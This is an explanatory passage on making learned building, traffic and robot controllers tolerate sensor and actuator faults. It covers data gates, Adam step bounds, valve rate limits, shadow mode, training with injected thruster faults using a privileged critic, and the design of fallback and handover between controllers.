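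The first gate avoids the zero-default error by keeping a memory m for each sensor and each five-minute slot of the day. After a real reading x, the memory becomes

$$m \leftarrow \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 m$$

The software therefore fills a gap at 3 pm on Wednesday with half of Tuesday's 3 pm reading plus a quarter of Monday's, and so on. Filled values never enter the memory, so the system does not learn from its own guesses. If the missing value is the temperature the forecaster was predicting, the software substitutes the forecast, so the error is zero and the model learns nothing from the gap. After a long outage, though, the memory would still hold the pattern from before the sensor failed, even if the season had changed.

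A false reading within the permitted range passes the first three gates, so the learning gate has to limit the damage. It works with an optimiser of the Adam type, a common training method that changes each of the model's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\bar v}}$$

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the correction for the latest error. ḡ is a running average of recent gradients, v̄ is a running average of their squares, and η is the learning rate. A huge error raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the step stays small. Ali and colleagues argue that one corrupt cycle can move each parameter by at most the learning rate, however large the error.

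That limit is slightly too tight for Adam's usual settings, which give the newest gradient a weight of 10% in ḡ and its square a weight of 0.1% in v̄. If a very large gradient follows a long run of tiny ones, the step is 0.1/√0.001 times the learning rate, or about 3.2 times. ḡ also keeps pushing the parameter in the same direction for several more cycles. The effect on each parameter is still bounded, but that doesn't limit the change in the forecast, since about 14,000 parameters can move at once.

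The argument also depends on the next reading being genuine and pulling the model back. That is a fair assumption for an isolated spike. Ali and colleagues found three in their records, of 5.1, 3.7 and 3.3 °C, and the forecaster settled within one, five and nine cycles, or 45 minutes at most. But a stuck or drifting sensor can pull the model in the same direction in every cycle, 288 times a day, while every reading passes all five gates. Such faults need the comparisons with other sensors described earlier.

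The gates do not yet protect the valves, because the controller that chooses valve positions does not receive the forecasts. Its protection comes from fixed limits on its commands. If ā is the last position carried out and a_t is the new request, the permitted position is

$$\bar a_t = \text{clip}\big(\bar a_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - \bar a_{t-1},\,-10,\,10),\;0,\;100\big)$$

where clip(x, low, high) keeps x between the two bounds. A valve can therefore move by at most 10 percentage points in five minutes. If a thermometer sticks at a cold value and the controller wants to close a valve that is 60% open, closing it takes at least 30 minutes. A single false reading can move it only to 50%. A further rule holds positions for three cycles and ignores changes of less than 2 points. None of these limits has parameters that training could change. They also delay correct responses, such as opening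 a valve when a room suddenly fills with people.

The controller had still run only in shadow mode, on 104 units from 19 September 2026, so none of its commands had reached a valve. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tests for liquid cooling in data centres, recommends shadow mode as a late step before deployment because operators can check a controller on live data "without any risk". Shadow mode can reveal bad inputs and strange commands. For example, Ali and colleagues saw the controller swing between extremes on fan-coil units, a type it had not been trained on. But shadow mode cannot show how a room would respond to the commands or test a handover, because the old controller never gives up control.

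### Training with injected faults

Controllers can also be trained with faults. Dropout and simulated detector failures during training helped some traffic controllers, though not always enough. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) examines what else the training needs.

They simulated a floating robot with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. It had to reach a target from up to 3 metres away and stay within 5 centimetres of it for 50 steps. If the controller asks thruster i for thrust u_i, the thruster delivers

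$$u_i^{\text{applied}} = s_i u_i + \delta_i$$

A working thruster has s = 1 and δ = 0. A weakened one has s below 1, a dead one has s = 0, and one stuck open has a positive δ, so it keeps pushing even without a command. The number of faulty thrusters in training rose gradually to a maximum of four.

The learning algorithm has two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic, or value estimator, predicts how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more likely if the result is better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is worse. Only the actor runs after deployment, so the critic can use information that the finished robot will not have. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez gave the critic, but not the actor, the true values of s and δ for every thruster.

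An example shows why it helps to include the faults in the critic's input. Suppose attempts average 90 points with sound thrusters and 30 with four faulty ones, and half of all attempts have faults. A critic without that input predicts 60 every time. An excellent attempt with faults that scores 40 then looks 20 points worse than expected, while a poor attempt without faults that scores 80 looks 20 points better. A critic with that input rates the first attempt 10 points better than expected and the second 10 points worse. Over enough attempts the first critic's errors should largely cancel out, but they make learning much noisier.

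The table shows how often controllers succeeded with four faulty thrusters.

| Controller | Faults in training? | What received the fault information | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | Nothing | 4.8% |
| With memory (best of four) | Yes | Nothing | 4.0% |
| Without memory | Yes | Critic only | 66.4% |
| With memory | Yes | Critic only | 70.2% |
| With memory | Yes | Actor, even after deployment | 82.4% |

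The fairest test of the critic compares the two controllers with memory that trained on faults, which scored 4.0% without the critic and 70.2% with it. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also credit the critic with the whole rise from 4.8% to 66.4% in controllers without memory, but the basic controller had never trained with faults, so that comparison changes both the critic and the training. Surprisingly, training with faults but no critic gave no benefit. Results varied widely between random seeds even with one faulty thruster, which suggests that the controllers in these runs had trouble learning the task, not that practice with faults is useless.

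The actor trained with the informed critic seems to have learned one way of moving that works reasonably well under many faults, rather than how to detect them. The version without memory cannot compare the thrust it commanded with the movement that followed, yet it did nearly as well as the version with memory. When four thrusters failed partway through an attempt, success rates fell by about 5 percentage points for both. But when all four faulty thrusters were completely dead, the version with memory succeeded in only 52.2% of attempts, compared with 80.1% for the controller that received the fault information.

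The tests used only types of fault that the robot had encountered in training. They did not cover thrusters that respond late or fire intermittently, which do not fit the formula. The robot's measurements of position and speed were also correct throughout. The same method could train a controller on false readings, since the true state is available in a simulator. But if a traffic policy reads zero from a detector and has no other evidence of whether the lane is empty or the detector is dead, an informed critic cannot supply the missing information. The policy can at best behave acceptably on average across the two cases.

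A controller can instead relearn after a fault occurs. *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas, 2020) simulated leaks in the six fuel tanks of a C-130 cargo plane, where a controller opens and closes valves to keep the plane balanced. The learned controllers updated their plans with a model of the leaking system and coped better than a predictive controller that did not learn. Relearning removes the need to practice with every leak in advance, but it requires a correct diagnosis, an accurate model and no more than one fault at a time, all of which Ahmed and colleagues assumed.

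### When handing back control fails

A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one becomes unreliable. It helps only if it handles the fault better than the learned controller does. In the traffic simulations of Li and colleagues, when two of the four sensors at each junction failed, switching from the learned controller CoLight to the hand-written pressure rule would have made trips longer, because that rule relies on the same sensors. Switching to fixed timing, which uses no sensors, would have made trips shorter. But when only one sensor failed, trips were shorter with CoLight than with either alternative. The best choice depends on how many sensors have failed as well as on which controller is simpler.

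A broken sensor can also affect when control is handed back. In the hotel system of Ali and colleagues, a unit in active control would return to shadow mode if its measured rate of comfort violations reached 60%. If its thermometer were stuck at a comfortable value, it would record no violations and the unit would never return. A thermometer stuck at a high value would trigger a needless return, and the old controller would then overcool the room if it read the same thermometer. Basing the trigger on a separate instrument avoids both problems. If every room reports violations at once, a shared measurement fault is a likely cause. Some load balancers ignore failed health checks for the same reason when too many fail together.

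In one simulated comparison, the existing control broke the comfort limits 57.4% of the time and the learned controller 42.3%. A trigger much stricter than the 60% threshold could have removed the learned controller even though it was the better of the two.

Repeated switching between controllers is another danger. Suppose a learned controller lets the water warm by 0.5 °F every five minutes, and the old one cools it at the same rate. If the old controller takes over at 46 °F and the learned one resumes at 45.5 °F, the plant completes 144 round trips a day. If the learned controller resumes only at 43 °F, the plant completes 24. Ali and colleagues leave a similar gap. Unless an operator intervenes, a unit becomes active only after at least five hours and with a predicted violation rate below 40%, and it becomes inactive again at 60%. The manual switch at Trane's sites prevents rapid cycling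 more firmly, but the plant loses savings until someone operates it.

Frequent switching also leaves less data to compare. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover, which removes about 8% of the data when control changes once a day. If control changed every hour, this rule would exclude all the data.

Even a single handover can cause a jump. Suppose the old controller holds a valve at 80% while the learned one, still in shadow mode, last requested 20%. If the software limited the next change relative to that request, the valve could drop by at least 50 points when the learned controller took over. Ali and colleagues avoid this by measuring the change from the last position applied, whichever controller chose it.

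The fallback controller also has to start from the state in which the learned controller left the plant. If the learned controller shut down a chiller ten minutes before the handover, and the two-hour limit on switching also applies to the fallback, the chiller stays off for another 110 minutes. The handover therefore has to happen when a breach is predicted, while there is still time to recover, rather than after one is measured.

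Many systems hold the last action when data stop arriving. This is safe only while that action still suits the conditions. A valve left 20% open at dawn may need to be much wider open by mid-afternoon. A service that keeps ten servers at 60% use will need 120% of their capacity if traffic doubles. A thruster command that was briefly right will push the floating robot past its target if it continues. A time limit on holding helps, but the designer must then choose what the controller does when the limit expires. A cooling plant might run a fixed schedule with some spare capacity, which wastes energy but needs few sensors. The floating robot has no equally safe default, since switching off every thruster leaves it drifting and does not stop one that is stuck open.

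A fallback can also become unreliable from lack of use. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the old controller ran the plant every other day, so operators would have noticed if it had stopped working. If a learned controller runs all the time, the old controller's rules may no longer match the plant after a few years of repairs and new equipment. Scheduled days under the old controller would test the fallback and provide fresh data for measuring how much energy the learned controller saves.
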